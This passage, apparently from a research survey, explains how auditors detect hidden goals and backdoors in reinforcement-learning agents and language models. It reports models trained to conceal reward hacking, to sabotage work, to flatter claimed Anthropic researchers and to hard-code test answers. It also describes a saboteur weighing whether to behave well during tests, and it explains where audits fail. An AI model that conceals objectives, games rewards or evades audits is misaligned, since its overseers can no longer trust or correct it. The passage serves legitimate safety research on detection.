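The agent also pursued the planted goal by accident. On a 23 × 23 grid with no holes, it went to the wrong destination without ever seeing the patch. The experimenters traced this to the same kind of unit, which left its normal range between steps 23 and 30 after a sequence of ordinary observations. An investigator who didn't know the trigger could therefore have discovered the second goal by running the agent in unfamiliar grids. Deleting observations one at a time might not have explained the behavior, because the sequence, rather than any single frame, seems to have caused it.

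A long-lasting change in memory doesn't prove that an agent has a backdoor. Yang and colleagues expect that a clean agent would also need such a change in some grids, for example to complete a long detour. They also point out that an agent could see a trigger and act normally until a critical decision much later, which would make the cause harder to trace.

Later detection methods look for the damage a backdoor does. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) reports that the switch is hard to recognise at the first step after the trigger, and that checking the total reward after 40 steps or more is safer. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) uses planning to search for sequences of events that make an agent receive little reward, and counts any such sequence as a trigger. Methods like these would miss a second goal that does not reduce the reward, such as visiting the lever on the way to the reward.

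In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) found that an agent's network activations in the Atari game Breakout differed when a backdoor trigger was present, even one designed to blend in with normal frames. A detector trained only on clean play could flag the difference without knowing the trigger. The detector works while the agent is running, so it gives no warning until the trigger occurs.

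### Audits of language models

The best-known test on a language model is the auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2025. They trained a model on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, supposedly make. One was scoring recipes higher if they contained chocolate. The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the errors and for keeping quiet about it.

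The model also began to exploit the other five, which training had never rewarded. A model that had learned only 47 separate habits would not be expected to do this. The result fits a more general objective of doing whatever reward models rate highly.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Two could use sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into features that people can often interpret.

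| Team | Access | Found the objective? | Hours until the key discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Yes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Yes | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights, training data | Yes | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation only | No | 14+ | 70+ |

Three of the four teams succeeded, all by finding the invented documents, which made up 1 in 10,000 of the pretraining documents they received. None of the three traced a decision to a past observation. The game is good evidence that access to training data helps when the data states the objective outright, but the data may not do so for an objective that arises by itself. Four teams of different sizes are also too few to rank the methods.

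One of the experimenters' own checks is closer to a test of memory. They gave the model several news articles, one of which described a newly discovered preference of reward models, such as for code blocks. Then they asked about an unrelated article and checked whether the answer followed that preference. As a control, they attributed the preference to other groups, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. The trained model followed the preference more often when the article attributed it to reward models, while the original model showed almost no difference.

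The control rules out the possibility that the model simply copies any preference it reads about. Replacing one earlier observation with a similar one changed the answer as the suspected objective predicts. But the test took place within a single prompt, so the information didn't have to be retained over many steps of action or preserved in a summary.

Anthropic reported in July 2025 that an automated investigator with data and interpretability tools solved the same game in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many runs raised this to 42%, partly because the investigator tended to fixate on its first idea in any single run. The developers had used this game to improve the investigator, so it may do worse on other games.

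Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, reproduced the model in December 2025 using Llama 3.3 70B. After the model was trained to conceal its objective, questioning almost never exposed it. Two indirect methods also failed, including one that has the model write the user's side of the conversation. In the original study, these methods had revealed information about the errors in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. But one internal feature was active where the model exploited an error, though it was also active on unrelated technical text. The replicators ran no auditing game, so it isn't known whether a team would have noticed the feature.

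In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. An automated investigator with ordinary chat access identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to generate many varied openings for the target model to complete, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the models' internals helped on some models but did worse than the best prompting tools overall. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%.

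The benchmark includes one conditional behaviour, in which the model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers. The investigator rarely found it through ordinary chat. With a tool that made the model write the user's messages, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

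In another behaviour, the model becomes drastically more cheerful over the course of a conversation. Summaries of test conversations described this escalation directly, but investigators mistook it for flattery. These models show that a pattern over time is easy to misinterpret, but they don't test whether a model stores an early observation and acts on it much later.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested three models trained to sabotage work at Anthropic and two benign ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher then had two hours to judge the models. The researcher identified all five correctly. The auditor's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

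The individual summaries almost always flagged the sabotage in the other two models, but averaging over thousands of transcripts hid it, much as averaging hides the bell. Reading the highest-scoring transcripts recovered the evidence. The saboteurs did not try to hide, and they responded mainly to the kind of task they were doing, not to something they had seen earlier. Of all these cases with known answers, only Yang's agents had to carry the signal through many later steps.

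### Goals that drift

Studies of goal drift do cover long histories, but the goals aren't hidden. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated share portfolio. The system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of the context, gave each agent a goal, such as minimizing carbon emissions. In the hardest tests, the agent first had to pursue a different goal, such as profit, for up to 64 steps and then return to the original one. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost always did this over more than 100,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps.

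Arike and colleagues then altered the histories to find the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with one repeated token of the same total length, most drift disappeared, so distance from the instruction wasn't the main cause. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with a meaningless sentence, agents failed to return to their task more often as the number of such replies grew. This suggests that agents imitate their own past behaviour. Most of the correlations behind that explanation were not statistically significant, and they treat it as suggestive.

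In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 2025 models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Pressure from news articles and staff messages no longer caused drift over 30 steps. But when the models took over from GPT-4o mini, with its drifting 30-step history in their context, several continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal in the system prompt. All the takeovers in this test used the same GPT-4o mini run, so drift rates might differ with another history.

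Giving one model another's history works like a memory-state swap, and in this test the model receiving the history partly adopted the goal in it. The swap doesn't isolate the effect of the goal, because the history also contains a portfolio of unsuitable shares. In another version of the test, models bought the right shares with new money but didn't sell the old ones. An agent that does this may have the right goal but be bad at selling shares that don't fit it.

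A goal-reversal test separates the effect of the instruction from that of the history more cleanly. After each model had pursued profit for 15 steps, the experimenters changed the goal in the original system prompt to low emissions and left the rest of the history unchanged. GPT and Gemini models reliably switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched.

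The models that switched relied on the instruction for their decision. For those that didn't switch, the 15 steps of profit-seeking worked like the cue agent's note, because they kept a copy of the old goal after the original was gone.

Changing the agent's history in different ways shows where a goal came from. A goal that persists when the agent starts with an empty memory and a neutral instruction comes from training. If the goal changes with the instruction, someone assigned it. If it appears only after some later observation, and replacing that observation and letting the agent continue makes it disappear, the agent acquired it in context, as the spending adviser seems to have done after one profitable purchase. Drift studies cover only assigned goals and goals acquired in context. Arike and colleagues say that they didn't investigate goals acquired in training.

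Finding a goal in an agent's memory doesn't show that the goal guides the agent. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes "behavioral state decay", in which information stored by a long-running agent stops influencing its actions. In tests by Mishra and Mishra, agents retrieved facts that they then failed to act on, and a stored goal could go unused in the same way.

### A test that joins the methods

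Attribution, replacement and swaps cover for one another's weaknesses if the investigator uses them together. For the agent with the bell, the picture of the junction has to come later than before, at step 8, for a reason that step 4 of the procedure makes clear:

1. List candidate objectives, such as reaching the reward or reaching the lever, and build layouts where they lead to different choices.
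2. Score the agent's past observations in those layouts as well as in ordinary ones. The bell scores 0 whenever the lever is beside the reward, because it doesn't change the turn.
3. Rerun the agent in the separated layouts with the bell, and again with an ordinary sound in its place.
4. Pause at step 5 of an episode with the bell, copy the memory state into an episode without it, and let that episode continue.

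The table shows what each agent would approach.

| Agent | Reward and lever together | Apart | Apart, after the bell | Apart, with a memory state from a bell episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward seeker | Both | Reward | Reward | Reward |
| Lever seeker | Both | Lever | Lever | Lever |
| Switches at the bell | Both | Reward | Lever | Lever |

The agent sees the picture at step 8, after the swap, so it has to apply whatever goal it received to a layout that the donor never saw. If it saw the picture before the swap, the copied memory state would include the donor's layout, and the agent might turn right just because the lever was on the right in the donor episode. The investigator should also put the lever on the left in half of the episodes, since a memory state that stored only "turn right" would otherwise look like a goal. An agent that chose sides at random would reach the lever in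 all 10 episodes about once in 1,000 tries.

The swap needs the usual controls, including a memory state from another episode without the bell. If the agent keeps notes or an external store, these have to be swapped along with the hidden state, because they may still contain the old goal. For a language-model agent, the equivalent is to put the early part of a history into a run whose later tasks are new.

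None of the studies described here carries out every step. The news-article check by Marks and colleagues corresponds to step 3, and the takeovers in Menon and colleagues are a rough version of step 4. Yang's edits come closest to the full sequence, and would come closer if the destinations changed places.

### Objections to the test

The test can only distinguish between objectives that somebody has listed. Any finite set of choices is consistent with many objectives, so an agent that approaches the lever every time may be seeking levers, metal objects or whatever is furthest from the reward. Someone has to think of these possibilities before designing new layouts to separate them. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues found that investigators struggle with this step. In one case, a tool correctly pointed to the input formats of programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking generic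 questions and never discovered that the model was hard-coding answers to its tests. Searching for levels where the agent falls short of the intended reward avoids some of this guesswork, though it would miss an objective that doesn't reduce the reward.

The agent may also have no single objective. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese around one maze, some agents reached it only from certain positions, seeking it in one part of the maze and behaving differently in another. Training did little to make such an agent consistent in situations that almost never arose, so its choice in a separated layout may be accidental rather than the result of a goal it already had. Testing many layouts shows how consistent the choices are. If they vary unpredictably, the reasonable conclusion is that the agent has no stable objective of the kind being tested.

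A capable agent might also notice that the situation is artificial. In the audit of saboteurs, one model reasoned about whether a request was real or a test, and considered that refusing it might build trust for later sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues didn't train any saboteurs to behave well during tests, and list this as future work. The behavior of such a saboteur would depend on signs of a test, and every layout the investigator builds might contain them. Using recorded real episodes with one small change reduces this risk, but limits which situations the investigator can create.

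Testing still can't find a rare condition if it is specific enough. A particular sequence of 20 fair binary observations turns up by chance about once in a million attempts, and an investigator who doesn't know the sequence has nothing to guide a random search. The agent in Yang's study also responded to accidental triggers its designers hadn't intended, which gives some hope of finding such conditions. But designers can penalize accidental activations during training, so future agents may not have these triggers.

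Finally, a goal that moves with a memory state may not be stored there. The agent with the bell may keep only one bit in memory, meaning "the bell rang", while its weights contain everything about seeking levers. Erasing that bit would stop the agent from pursuing the lever in this episode, but the agent would pursue it again the next time the bell rang. Finding the memory that selects a goal is enough to interrupt the behaviour, but removing the goal would take further training and then a repeat of the test with the bell.
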